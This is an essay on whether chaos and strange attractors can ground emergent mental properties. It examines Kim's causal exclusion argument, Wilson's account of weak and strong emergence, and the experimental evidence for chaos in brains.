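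Chaos may be contextually emergent because it depends on classical state spaces, which quantum mechanics does not have. In classical mechanics, a point in state space gives a particle an exact position x and an exact momentum p. In quantum mechanics, the uncertainties in these quantities obey:

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. No quantum state corresponds to a single point, so a quantum system has no classical trajectories, and therefore no attractors or basins in the ordinary sense. Two isolated quantum systems that start in nearly identical states and evolve under the same laws also remain exactly as similar as they were at the start.

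The last point is a weak reason, because two probability distributions over a classical state space also keep the same degree of overlap as they evolve, even if every trajectory is chaotic. A better reason is that an isolated quantum system confined to a limited region has discrete energy levels. Its state is therefore a combination of oscillations at fixed frequencies, like regular classical motion that winds around a torus.

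Yet large objects do behave chaotically. Saturn's moon Hyperion, for example, tumbles irregularly as it orbits. The physicist Wojciech Zurek estimated in 1998 that if Hyperion were isolated, its quantum behaviour would depart from the classical prediction within about twenty years. He argued that this does not happen because constant interaction with light and dust suppresses quantum interference, a process called decoherence. Nathan Wiebe and Leslie Ballentine replied in 2005 that the limited precision of observations is enough to explain why Hyperion appears classical.

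If Zurek is right, Hyperion's chaos depends on the light and dust around the moon as well as on the moon itself. But the light and dust are physical too, so a reductionist can include them in the lower-level description. Nagel's own derivation of the gas law needed assumptions about the container and the distribution of the molecules. Contextual emergence therefore conflicts with reduction only if the context cannot be described in lower-level terms. That may be the case here, because physicists still disagree about whether decoherence explains why measurements have single, definite results.

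None of this gives chaos the special role Newman wanted. A pendulum's state of rest is also a point with an exact position and momentum, so it needs a classical state space as much as a strange attractor does. If needing a classical context makes chaos emergent, it makes the resting pendulum emergent too.

### Deducing novel behaviour

In *Less is Different*, Jeremy Butterfield (2011) argues that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with some other class of systems, such as the system's parts or simpler versions of it. He defines reduction, much as Nagel did, as deduction with the help of suitable definitions. Butterfield argues that one can deduce novel behaviour by letting some parameter go to infinity, because the behaviour at the limit is new compared with what happens at any finite value. This is his answer to the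 objection that nothing novel can be deduced, since the conclusion of a valid argument adds nothing to its premises.

One of his examples is a roulette wheel that Henri Poincaré discussed. Suppose the wheel has N red arcs alternating with N black arcs, all of equal width. The ball may be likelier to stop in some places than in others, as long as its probability density changes smoothly. Neighbouring red and black arcs then have nearly equal chances. If the circumference is 1 and the density never changes faster than at a rate M, adding up the differences gives:

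|P(red) − ½| ≤ M/8N

As N goes to infinity, the probability of red becomes exactly ½, whatever the original density. This result is deduced, and it is also novel, because no finite wheel guarantees it, and robust, because the details of the spin make no difference. Butterfield adds that a weaker version appears before the limit, and that only this version is physically real. With 18 arcs of each colour and M = 4, for example, the probability of red is between 47 and 53 per cent.

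The same inequality applies to chaos. One example is the map that doubles an angle at each step, where the question is whether the angle is in the first or second half of the circle after n steps. The starting angles that give each answer form 2ⁿ alternating pairs of arcs. After ten steps, N is 1,024, so with M = 4 the probability of either answer is within 0.0005 of ½. Sensitive dependence makes individual outcomes hard to predict, but also makes these probabilities almost independent of the distribution of starting angles.

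Another of Butterfield's examples, fractals, bears on the objection that real systems have fractal structure on only a few scales. In the earlier example, stretching and folding divides a rectangle into seven strips, three of which remain undecided. If the strips have equal widths, then after n steps there are 3ⁿ undecided strips, each 7ⁿ times narrower than the rectangle. In the limit, a cross-section has a dimension of ln 3/ln 7, or about 0.56. At any finite stage the strips have some width, so the dimension is strictly 1. But even if the folding stops after three steps, an observer who magnifies the view sevenfold will find three times as many strips, and can repeat this twice more. On Butterfield's view, this limited regularity is what exists in nature, and the perfect fractal is a way of deducing it.

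Butterfield also rejects the idea, close to Newman's second clause, that emergence is just supervenience without finite definitions. He argues that an infinite list of the ways a system could have some property gives little insight, because supervenience allows the items to be completely unlike one another. In his examples, the process of taking the limit explains the novel behaviour.

Some of the disagreement is therefore about the word "reduction". The logistic map's first doublings reduce to its rule under Butterfield's definition, since a few lines of algebra show that the cycle of four begins at 1 + √6. McGivern and Rueger's definition implies that the van der Pol oscillator's steady swing does not reduce to the limit at which ε is zero, but Butterfield could agree with them on every fact about the oscillator. McGivern and Rueger (2010) note in *Emergence in physics* that some philosophers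 start from intuitions about emergence and look for cases that fit, while others start from cases in science and build a definition around them, so such disputes are to be expected.

The dispute over context is substantive, because it concerns whether the lower-level theory can supply everything that a derivation needs. The question of what kind of novelty matters is substantive too. Kistler counts a property as new only if it brings new causal powers that correspond to new laws. Butterfield requires only new and robust behaviour. A population acquires such behaviour when a slightly larger multiplier makes it alternate between two values.

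## Can emergent properties be causes?

Kistler's demand that an emergent property bring new causal powers is hard to meet. Most people assume that mental properties have effects, such as thirst making someone reach for water. But if physical causes already account for every movement of the arm, it is unclear what the thirst contributes. Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into an argument against any view on which the mind depends on the brain without being reducible to it. Macdonald and Macdonald (2010), in *Emergence and Downward Causation*, quote Kim's remark that emergent properties "must do some serious causal work" and accept the challenge.

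### The exclusion argument

Suppose that a woman's thirst, M, causes a desire for a glass of water, M*. Let P be the brain state on which her thirst supervenes, and P* the brain state on which the desire supervenes. Kim's argument, which Campbell and Bickhard also set out, then runs as follows:

1. **Supervenience.** P* is enough for the desire, and the desire could not occur without P* or some other suitable brain state.
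2. So the thirst can cause the desire only by causing P*. This would be downward causation, in which a higher-level property affects something at a lower level.
3. **Causal closure.** P* is physical, so if it has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. The obvious candidate is P.
4. **Distinctness.** The thirst is not identical to P.
5. P* therefore has two sufficient causes, M and P, and the same is true whenever a mental state has an effect.
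6. **No systematic double causation.** Effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
7. So the thirst does not cause P*, and it does not cause the desire either.

Two people can break a window by throwing stones at the same moment, each hard enough to break it alone. But that is a coincidence, and it would be bizarre if something similar happened every time anyone acted on a desire. Causal closure implies only that a physical cause is enough, so it does not by itself rule out a mental cause as well. Ruling that out also requires the premises that the mental cause is distinct from the physical one and that effects do not regularly have two sufficient causes.

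Kim's argument also allows wholes to do things that their parts can't. A ten-kilogram weight can tip a balance that none of its parts would tip alone. The argument concerns the relation between two properties of the same whole at the same time, such as a person's thirst and the total state of her brain.

Since the premises can't all be true if mental properties are causes, each theory of mind has to give something up. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, a summary of her 2021 book, sorts the options in roughly this way:

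| Position | What it gives up | What it implies about thirst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substance dualism | Dependence on the physical | Thirst does not depend on a brain state in the way Kim assumes |
| Eliminativism | The reality of mental properties | Nobody is ever thirsty |
| Epiphenomenalism | Mental causes | Thirst exists but has no effects |
| Reductive physicalism | Distinctness | Thirst is a physical state |
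| Strong emergentism | Causal closure | Thirst has effects that physical causes alone do not explain |
| Non-reductive physicalism | The general ban on double causation | Thirst and the brain state both cause the reaching, harmlessly |

Kim preferred reduction. The early emergentist Samuel Alexander had already mocked epiphenomenalism for treating the mind as "a species of noblesse which depends on the work of its inferiors". Campbell and Bickhard conclude instead that physicalists are wrong to assume that the world ultimately consists of particles. They argue that modern physics describes only processes, on various scales. But this doesn't obviously help, because P and P* could be processes too. If the small-scale processes in the brain are enough to bring about P*, we still have to ask what the thirst adds.

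### Newman's two answers

One of Newman's two answers to Kim was that the causal powers of an emergent property supervene on physical powers. This makes the emergent property less of a rival to the physical one, but it leaves open how their powers are related. If the thirst's power to move the arm is one of P's own powers, Newman needs to explain how the thirst can have it without simply being P. If it is a further power that always accompanies P's, the movement has two sufficient causes, which is what Kim objected to. Supervenience, which was already one of Kim's premises, is compatible with both.

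Newman's other answer was that the same argument would refute functionalism. He was right, but Kim accepted the consequence for functional properties that nobody can reduce. Campbell and Bickhard report Kim's example of the sleeping pill Seconal. The pill's chemical properties put people to sleep. Being sleep-inducing is just having *some* property that does this, and it has no further effect. Kim thought a functional property could be a cause if each instance of it was just an instance of the physical property that plays the role, and the cohesiveness of water meets this condition.

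So the comparison with functionalism does little to help Newman. In Kim's view, a functional property can be a cause because we can identify its occurrences with physical ones, and Newman's second clause requires this to be impossible for emergent properties. Newman could reply that his clause rules out only *knowing* of such an identity, so an occurrence of thirst might still be physical and have physical effects. But then thirst would have those effects because of an identity that reductionists accept.

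### New powers

A strong emergentist denies causal closure. In 1994 Timothy O'Connor proposed a definition of emergence that takes this route. A property of a complex object is emergent, on his definition, if it:

1. supervenes on properties of the object's parts;
2. does not belong to any of those parts;
3. is distinct from any structural property of the object;
4. has direct, "downward" influence on how the parts behave.

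A structural property consists in an object's parts having certain other properties and relations. Being a wall, for example, consists in some bricks being arranged in a certain way. Macdonald and Macdonald use a very similar definition, but their last clause requires only that the property influence how the object behaves.

Newman did not accept O'Connor's fourth clause, and none of his own three conditions mentions causes. This suits his examples, because ordinary forces already determine how the parts of a chaotic fluid move, which leaves no room for an emergent property to influence them directly. But it also means that a property could be emergent by Newman's definition and have no effects at all.

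Mark Bedau complained in 1997 that strong emergence is "uncomfortably like magic". A strongly emergent property's new causal power can't come from combining the powers of the parts, because then it wouldn't be new, and science has no other model of where it might come from.

Wilson tries to supply one. By a power she means only what a feature contributes to an object's effects. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass. On her account, M is strongly emergent from P if M depends on P and has at least one power not identical to any power of P. She suggests that powers rest on fundamental interactions, as the magnet's power to attract pins rests on electromagnetism. A strongly emergent power would rest on a further interaction that operates only in sufficiently complex systems. Newton's law F = ma could still hold, because the new interaction would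 add a component to the total force F. Experiments might reveal the interaction through apparent violations of conservation laws. Wilson cites the weak nuclear interaction as a precedent, since physicists introduced it after energy seemed to go missing in beta decay, which occurs in complex systems, namely atomic nuclei.

This is a good answer to the charge of magic, because it turns strong emergence into a hypothesis that scientists could test. The precedent is less convincing, because Wolfgang Pauli accounted for the missing energy by proposing a new particle, the neutrino. The weak interaction also isn't limited to complex systems, since it makes the muon decay, and the muon has no parts.

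Brian McLaughlin's history of British emergentism treated emergent forces as possible but nonexistent. These forces would depend directly on the arrangement of particles across a whole region, such as a brain. In *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), he draws on the physicist Sean Carroll to argue that physics now gives a stronger reason to reject them. In quantum field theory, what a field does at a point depends directly only on the fields at that point and how they are changing there. Physicists could add new particles and forces to the theory, but not forces that depend directly on a whole arrangement. Brains are well within the range of conditions for which the theory has succeeded.

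Wilson (2024), in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, gives four replies:

- The theory is less local than textbooks suggest. To get well-defined quantities, physicists have to average a field over a small region, and the theory leaves open what happens at the very shortest distances.
- Physicists have worked on non-local versions of it since the 1940s.
- A strongly emergent power might come from a new field that interacts with the known ones, without any influence travelling faster than light.
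- Particle experiments usually involve only a few particles at a time, so it is an extrapolation to assume that the same equations hold in a brain.

The averaging does not help much, because a departure from locality at tiny distances is very different from a force that responds to a whole brain. The new field raises a similar difficulty. If it interacts with other fields point by point, it is hard to see how it could operate in a brain but not in a rock, since conditions at some point might be the same in both. Wilson's remark about experiments is harder to dismiss, and Carroll himself acknowledges the limitation. The remark leaves strong emergence possible but gives no evidence that it occurs. Newman can't use this possibility anyway, because he wanted emergence without additional laws.

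### Fewer powers

Wilson's alternative keeps causal closure. M is weakly emergent from P if M depends on P and has some, but not all, of P's powers. If we write C(M) for the set of powers that M has on a particular occasion, the two kinds of emergence are:

weak: ∅ ≠ C(M) ⊊ C(P)

strong: C(M) ⊄ C(P)

The first line means that M has at least one power, that P has all of M's powers, and that P also has others. The second means that M has a power P lacks. A property can't be both weakly and strongly emergent from the same base on the same occasion.

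A brain state can make someone reach for a drink and also produce a particular reading on an electrode. Thirst has the power to cause the reaching but need not have the power to cause that exact reading, because a slightly different brain state could underlie the same thirst. Wilson argues that thirst is therefore distinct from the brain state but does not compete with it as a cause of the reaching, because they share a single power to cause it. Similarly, when a plane lands, the plane and its wheels both touch the runway through the same contact.

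Wilson argues that an emergent property can be autonomous by having fewer powers than the state it depends on, because the smaller set can include just the powers that matter to an effect. For example, a thirsty person would still have reached for a drink if her thirst had depended on a different brain state.

Karen Bennett, another contributor to the 2024 symposium, thinks non-reductive physicalists can answer Kim without talk of shared powers. She proposes that M and P overdetermine an effect e only if two conditions both hold:

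- If M had occurred without P, e would still have occurred.
- If P had occurred without M, e would still have occurred.

The conditions also have to describe real possibilities. If P guarantees M, P cannot occur without M, so the second condition fails this requirement and the double causation is harmless. Wilson objects that Billy and Suzy might agree to throw at a window only if both throw. Neither would then have thrown alone, yet they overdetermine the breakage. But Bennett's conditions concern what would happen if one of them did throw alone. A single throw would still break the window, so her test correctly counts this case as overdetermination.

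Macdonald and Macdonald defend emergent causes in a third way. They take an event to be an object's having a property at a time, and unlike Kim they allow one event to involve two properties. The woman's being thirsty and her being in brain state P could then be a single event, even though thirst and P are different properties. That event can cause P*, so no second cause is needed. As with anomalous monism, the mental event then has effects, but this doesn't show that its being mental makes a difference. Macdonald and Macdonald recognize this and treat the relevance of mental properties as a separate problem.

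One of McLaughlin's doubts about Wilson's weak emergence is that a basic law of nature might link P to thirst even if thirst had only some of P's powers. Physicalism would then be false, because thirst would depend on a law of the kind Smart called a nomological dangler, yet Wilson's definition would count the emergence as weak. Wilson concedes that there may well be a case for amending the definition to require that any law linking P to thirst hold because of physical laws and conditions. The amendment seems necessary, but it brings back Horgan's demand that physicalists explain why the mental supervenes on the physical. A defence of mental causation can't meet that demand by itself.

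McLaughlin also finds the shared causation unexplained, because the effects would have happened at the same time and in the same way without the emergent event. He adds that functionalists need not accept it, since they can say that the physical state causes the reaching and the functional state only helps explain it. Wilson answers that this is too weak. Pain is supposed to cause avoidance, and if it only helps explain avoidance, a reductionist could treat it as a convenient way of talking. Her answer shows what people want from mental causes, but someone who agrees with Kim could reply that mental states may not be causes of that kind.

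### Degrees of freedom

A set of powers is hard to inspect, so Wilson offers a more practical sign of weak emergence, the elimination of degrees of freedom. A system's degrees of freedom are the independent quantities that someone has to specify to apply the relevant laws to it. Physicists need to know about spin to apply quantum mechanics to the particles in a planet, but they can calculate the planet's orbit from Newton's laws without it. Wilson argues that a feature is weakly emergent when it results from physical constraints that eliminate degrees of freedom in this way. Such a feature depends entirely on the lower level, but it can't be identical to a lower-level state, because it lacks information that the lower-level laws require.

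A reductionist might answer that leaving out information produces a less detailed description of the same thing, as a road map leaves out the hills. Wilson does not claim to refute this answer. She aims to show that there is a coherent way to take emergence at face value, and she thinks opponents have to give reasons for not doing so.

Wilson mentions being in the basin of a strange attractor as an example of the sort of feature an emergentist might investigate. But she does not think that nonlinearity or unpredictability makes a feature emergent. Mill and Broad could reasonably take failures of additivity and prediction as signs of fundamentally new powers, she argues, but later scientists discovered and built many nonlinear systems that clearly had none. She now sees little support for strong emergence in complex systems without minds. (She does think there is good reason to believe in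 strongly emergent free will.)

She also does not think that the usual arguments for weak emergence in complex systems succeed as they stand. Bedau's appeal to simulation, for example, leaves a reductionist some ways to account for the same facts. She thinks the elimination of degrees of freedom can supply what these arguments lack in some cases, such as systems that behave alike near a critical point whatever they are made of, and perhaps gliders in the Game of Life and flocks of birds. The relevant feature of these cases is that many small-scale details stop mattering, whereas small details of a chaotic system's starting state continue to affect its behavior.

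### A driven pendulum

The strongly damped pendulum that Motter and Campbell describe, which ends up rotating one way or the other, is simple enough to test these ideas. Its equation of motion has the form:

d²θ/dt² = −γ dθ/dt − k sin θ + f sin ωt

Here θ is the angle, and the terms on the right represent friction, gravity and the driving force. Suppose that a bell rings only if the pendulum settles into counterclockwise rotation. Let P be the pendulum's exact initial state, meaning its angle, its velocity and how far the driving force is through its cycle. Let M be the property of being in the counterclockwise basin.

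P and the equation together determine everything that follows, including whether the bell rings. The equation has terms for friction, gravity and the drive, but none for the basin, so a physicist who had never heard of basins would calculate the same motion. M therefore has no causal power that P lacks, and it is not strongly emergent.

M and P don't compete as causes either. With the settings of the drive fixed, P could not occur without M, because the equation determines which states belong to the basin. By Bennett's test, this makes the double causation harmless. The link between P and M is also purely mathematical, so it doesn't require the additional basic law that worried McLaughlin. Pain is a harder case, because nobody has derived it from a brain state in this way.

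But the basin does have one advantage. If the pendulum had started a hair's breadth away in the same basin, the bell would still have rung. If it had started in the other basin, the bell would have stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists difference-making of this kind among the ways in which weak emergentists explain how a property can be distinctively effective without having a new power. In terms of information, if half the starting states lead to each outcome, then:

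I(bell; M) = I(bell; P) = 1 bit

I(bell; M given P) = 0

The basin gives the same information about the bell as the exact state does, but leaves out the digits of the angle and velocity that don't affect the bell. It makes no difference to the bell beyond the one the exact state makes.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the definition of the basin already mentions the outcome. Saying that the pendulum ended up rotating counterclockwise because it was in the counterclockwise basin is like saying that a pill put someone to sleep because it was sleep-inducing. A basin explains more when we can describe it without mentioning the outcome. For example, a marble's starting position to the left of a ridge explains why it rolled into the left-hand valley. Where the boundary between basins is a fractal, as it is for this pendulum, there may be no comparably simple description. The fractal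 boundary makes the outcome hard to predict, and it also makes citing the basin as the cause less informative.

The pendulum's basins are more important as causes because neither of its attractors is strange. Once the pendulum has settled, its direction of rotation and the current point in the drive's cycle determine its angle and velocity. The exact starting state no longer matters, so this is a good example of eliminated degrees of freedom. By contrast, Sommerer's particle has a strange attractor in each of two valleys. Its basin determines which valley it ends up in, but its position within that valley still depends on details of the starting state that the basin doesn't specify.

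## Evidence for and against chaos in the brain

Newman's proposal can apply to the mind only if brains have strange attractors. An irregular recording doesn't show this, because random disturbances also make a signal irregular. The brain would have to follow a deterministic rule closely enough, and for long enough, to settle onto an attractor, and its motion there would have to be chaotic. In practice the attractor would also have to be low-dimensional, meaning that a handful of variables could describe the motion on it. Newman's definition doesn't mention dimension, but the methods available when he wrote could not distinguish an attractor with hundreds of dimensions from noise.

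### The rabbit olfactory bulb

The best-known evidence came from Walter Freeman's laboratory at Berkeley. Skarda and Freeman (1987), in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, described experiments on the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. The laboratory trained five thirsty rabbits to lick in response to one odour, which came two seconds before a drink of water, and only to sniff at another, which came without water. A square grid of 64 electrodes covered about a fifth of the surface of each rabbit's left bulb and recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), which shows the combined electrical activity of many cells.

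When a rabbit breathed in, a burst of oscillation ran through the whole olfactory bulb. All 64 traces had the same waveform, and only its strength varied from place to place. In four rabbits, the pattern of strengths indicated which odour the animal had smelled far more often than expected by chance. It did not in the fifth rabbit, which had not learned to tell the odours apart. New patterns appeared only when the training gave an odour a consequence. These results are good evidence that the patterns are related to learning, but they are not evidence of chaos.

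Skarda and Freeman used chaos to explain the background activity between bursts. They acknowledged that this activity was statistically indistinguishable from filtered noise, but called it chaotic for two reasons. One was a preliminary estimate that its dimension was between 4 and 7. The other was a model that used linked differential equations to represent the bulb and two connected areas. The model produced chaotic activity like the resting EEG, bursts like those during inhalation and, with slightly different settings, spikes like those of an epileptic seizure. But it represented each area as a single unit, so it could not reproduce the spatial patterns that distinguished the odours.

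From all this they proposed that each learned odour has its own attractor, a limit cycle, which is a regular oscillation like that of a pendulum clock. The limit cycles appear when the animal breathes in and vanish when it breathes out. While they are present, the odour puts the bulb into the basin of one of them. An unfamiliar odour leaves the bulb in a chaotic "I don't know" state, from which training can create a new limit cycle.

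Nobody observed these attractors, and Skarda and Freeman labelled their diagram of them hypothetical. They analysed 76-millisecond stretches, which fit about one and a half to seven cycles at the frequencies they studied. That is too few to show that an oscillation is settling into a repeating loop.

The account would not help Newman much even if it were correct, because a limit cycle is not a strange attractor. On this account, when a rabbit recognises a smell, its brain activity is in the basin of an ordinary attractor, and the strange attractor occurs when the rabbit is at rest or fails to recognise a smell. *On the existence and the role of chaotic processes* similarly reports that, in Freeman's recordings, the dimension fell towards that of a limit cycle when an animal identified a learned odour.

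In a commentary published with the article, A. Babloyantz pointed to similar findings from human EEGs, including low-dimensional chaos in a petit mal seizure. But such a seizure briefly interrupts awareness, so it is an odd choice for studying the basis of mental states.

### How researchers estimated the dimension of an EEG

Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia published the usual method in 1983. An EEG channel gives only one changing voltage, whereas the state of the brain involves many variables. To get round this, a researcher takes m readings, each separated from the next by a fixed delay τ, and treats them as the coordinates of one point:

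(x(t), x(t + τ), …, x(t + (m − 1)τ))

As t advances, the points trace a trajectory. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that if a deterministic system has no noise and m is large enough, a trajectory built this way generally has the same structure as the system's own.

The researcher then calculates C(r), the share of all pairs of points that are closer together than r. If the points lie along a line, halving r halves the number of close pairs, and if they lie on a surface, it leaves a quarter. In general, for small r:

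C(r) ∝ r^D

Researchers calculate the correlation dimension, D, for increasing values of m, the number of dimensions in which the data are plotted. D should keep rising for noise, which fills whatever space it is given, but level off for a low-dimensional attractor. When an estimate levelled off at 5, say, it seemed to show that a few variables governed the brain activity.

But the estimate of D can level off for filtered noise too, because filtering smooths a signal and makes consecutive readings nearly equal. Suppose there are 10,000 points in six dimensions, with coordinates spread evenly and independently over their range. By chance, about 43 of the 50 million pairs will be within a twentieth of the range in every coordinate. If the signal always moves by less than a twentieth of its range between readings, however, all 9,999 pairs of consecutive points will be that close as well. These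 points lie along a curve, which is one-dimensional, so they lower the estimate of D. Leaving out pairs that are close together in time corrects this.

Short recordings can also make estimates of the dimension D unreliable. Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle argued in 1992 that N readings cannot support an estimate of D above about 2 log₁₀N. With 1,000 readings the limit is about 6, so an estimate of 5 or 6 may reflect the length of the recording rather than the brain.

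### Surrogate data

James Theiler and his colleagues developed a way to check such estimates against noise that closely matches the recording. In its simplest form, the test works as follows:

1. Split the recording into waves of different frequencies, each with a strength and a phase, which is its position in its cycle at the start.
2. Keep the strengths, choose new phases at random and add the waves together again. The result, called a surrogate, has the same mix of frequencies as the recording and the same correlations between nearby readings, but is otherwise random.
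3. Repeat this until there are, for example, 39 surrogates.
4. Estimate the dimension of the recording and of every surrogate in exactly the same way.
5. If the recording has the highest or the lowest of the 40 values, reject the hypothesis that it is filtered noise. Filtered noise would give such a result only 5% of the time.

A recording can differ from its surrogates without being chaotic. It may come from a random process with nonlinear rules, or from a process whose properties drift during the recording.

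Theiler and Rapp (1996), in *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, reanalysed single-channel EEGs from healthy people that had earlier appeared to be low-dimensional. Rapp had helped produce some of the early dimension estimates. After correcting for correlations between nearby readings and comparing the EEGs with surrogate data, he and Theiler concluded that the low dimension was an artefact and that filtered noise might be a better model. The correlation dimension was also poor at distinguishing EEGs recorded at rest from those recorded during mental activity.

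Other researchers found some structure that filtered noise lacks. Milan Palus analysed two-hour recordings of five volunteers, awake and asleep, and detected a nonlinear component, but it was inconsistent with low-dimensional chaos. Müller-Gerking (1996) also reported nonlinearity, but described it as weak. The main evidence for strange attractors in the human brain therefore collapsed in the year Newman published "Emergence and Strange Attractors". Theiler and Rapp acknowledged that other measures, or recordings from many channels at once, might reveal something they had missed. High-dimensional chaos could also have passed for noise in their tests.

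Some theorists moved towards high-dimensional chaos. Ichiro Tsuda, in *Toward an interpretation of dynamic neural activity*, contrasts simple behaviour on low-dimensional attractors with "chaotic itinerancy", in which a high-dimensional system wanders from the neighbourhood of one attractor to the neighbourhood of another. Chaotic itinerancy may be more realistic, but it does not fit Newman's account. A system in an attractor's basin ends up on that attractor and stays there, so a system that keeps moving on was never in the basin in the ordinary sense.

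### Chaos in cells and chaos in models

The evidence for chaos is much better in single cells than in large networks. Korn and Faure's review, *Is there chaos in the brain?* (2003), concluded that researchers had convincingly proved chaos only in nerve fibres and in single or coupled cells. Research on large networks had relied more on simulations than on experiments. Korn and Faure were sympathetic to the idea that chaos exists at every level of the nervous system. They thought that later work had often vindicated the field's pioneers, but they called the pioneers' conclusions "hasty".

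Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito (2020), in *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature*, list only four clear cases of chaos in living things. Two are the squid giant axon, a nerve fibre thick enough to experiment on easily, and heart cells, both under regular stimulation. The others are a pacemaker neuron of the sea slug *Onchidium* and a cell of the alga *Nitella*. In each case researchers could compare their measurements with a good theoretical model. Chaos in a cell is weak evidence about minds, since it also occurs in algae, which have no nervous system.

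It is much easier to produce chaos in a model network. In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied networks of N units with random connections:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the activity of unit i, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection from unit j. The strengths are random, with mean zero and variance g²/N. In a large network, the activity dies away if g is less than 1 and becomes chaotic if g is greater than 1. Researchers can check this by running the model twice from almost identical starting states, but they can't do the same with a living brain because they can't return it to an earlier state.

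Chaos in a model is therefore evidence about the brain only if the model is accurate in the relevant respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the faithful model assumption, and adds that it is hard to identify what stretches and folds the trajectories from a series of measurements alone. Skarda and Freeman openly acknowledged the assumptions in their own model. For instance, it required certain cells in the bulb's outer layer to excite one another, but the evidence on this was mixed and the usual view was that small cells of this chemical type inhibit their neighbours.

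### One extra spike

An experiment on rats came closer to testing sensitive dependence in living tissue. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues studied the barrel cortex, which processes signals from the whiskers. Using recordings from inside neurons, they found that one extra spike, or nerve impulse, in a single neuron leads to about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. In separate recordings, a single spike detectably raised the firing rate of the surrounding network. If each new spike caused 28 more without limit, the fifth round would contain about 17 million. Brain activity stays within bounds, so something limits this growth, but small disturbances clearly grow.

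Chaos requires the underlying process to be deterministic, so growing disturbances alone do not establish it. Korn and Faure note that the ion channels in a neuron's membrane open and close with the statistics of a random process. A network that amplifies small differences will amplify this randomness too.

London and colleagues calculated that amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of the stimulus. They called this variation "pure noise" that carries no information. They concluded that the cortex could compute reliably only by using firing rates or by producing large, very fast jumps in voltage, which turned out to be very rare. If they are right, the brain works by ignoring the details that sensitive dependence magnifies, which is awkward for Newman.

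Some of the cortex is less noisy. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from barrel cortex neurons in mice that were using their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the variation in spike count from touch to touch was often the smallest possible. (Spikes come in whole numbers, so a neuron that averages half a spike per touch must have a variance of at least 0.25. Purely random firing would give 0.5.) The activity of these neurons closely followed events at the whiskers, so amplified disturbances had little effect on it.

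However, *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex moved a whisker, and stimulating one in the barrel cortex had a weak but statistically significant effect on behaviour. These results support the idea that microscopic events can affect behaviour, but they are not evidence of a strange attractor.

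### Testing noisy recordings for chaos

Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito combined several newer techniques into an automatic test that sorts recordings into random, periodic and chaotic. The program first compares the recording with surrogates, using a measure of how varied the ups and downs of successive readings are. If the recording does not differ enough from the surrogates, the program classifies it as random. Otherwise it removes noise, thins out the readings if they are too close together and applies the 0–1 test.

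The 0–1 test uses the readings to steer an imaginary point across a plane. If φ(n) is the nth reading and c is a fixed angle, the point's coordinates p and q change as follows:

p(n + 1) = p(n) + φ(n) cos cn

q(n + 1) = q(n) + φ(n) sin cn

The point generally stays within a limited region if the readings are periodic, but drifts away like a speck of dust in water if they are chaotic. The test converts this drift into a score K, which is close to 0 for periodic readings and close to 1 for chaotic ones. Random readings also make the point drift, so the program has to exclude them first.

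The program correctly classified all 100 noise-free simulations of the chaotic Lorenz system. When Toker and colleagues added measurement noise with a standard deviation 40% as large as the signal's, the program classified only 36 correctly. On eight simulated systems they had not used to tune the program, accuracy was 96% without noise and 84% with this much noise. *Chaos Detection in Noisy Signals Using Refined Signal Representations* (2026) puts the accuracy without noise at 90% when there are 1,000 readings instead of 10,000. It also gives an example of how noise can cause an error in the 0–1 test, in which a noisy periodic signal scored 0.997 before denoising.

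Physiologists had debated for decades whether the irregularity of the human heartbeat is chaotic. The program classified 13 of 15 heart recordings as random, two as periodic and none as chaotic. Toker and colleagues point out that every real organism contains some randomness, so a test can show at most that a process is *mainly* deterministic and chaotic. They think certainty is possible only in a computer model without measurement noise.

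Other methods handle noise less well. *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos* (2025) warns that one direct way of estimating Lyapunov exponents cannot show whether chaos or noise is driving trajectories apart. Most tests also assume that the system's behaviour does not change during the recording, which is rarely true of a brain.

### Waking, anaesthesia and seizures

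Recent research has mostly concerned how close the brain is to the edge of chaos, the boundary between stable and chaotic behaviour. Toker, Pappas, Lendner and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, applied the 0–1 test to recordings from the cortex of humans and macaques during normal waking, anaesthesia, generalized seizures and the effects of psychedelic drugs. They concluded that the slow oscillations of the waking cortex are near the edge of chaos, that they move away from it in unconscious states, and that psychedelics may bring them closer to it. They also suggested, based on EEGs of patients with disorders of consciousness, that doctors might use distance from the edge as an index of consciousness.

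A 2024 follow-up, *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*, used recordings from human patients, rats and mice to study communication between the cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays signals to the cortex. The anaesthetic propofol and one type of generalized seizure weakened the influence of slow activity in one region on fast activity in the other, while the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT strengthened it. The researchers proposed that movement towards or away from the edge of chaos may explain these changes.

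In models, the brain can be chaotic during unconsciousness. In Steyn-Ross, Steyn-Ross and Sleigh (2012), *Chaotic dynamics underpins the slow oscillation of general anesthesia and nonREM sleep*, chaotic waves crossing a simulated cortex produce the slow rhythm of anaesthesia. A related model predicts weak chaos during waking, strong chaos under propofol and periodic activity during seizures. If this is right, a person's brain could become more chaotic as their mental activity decreases.

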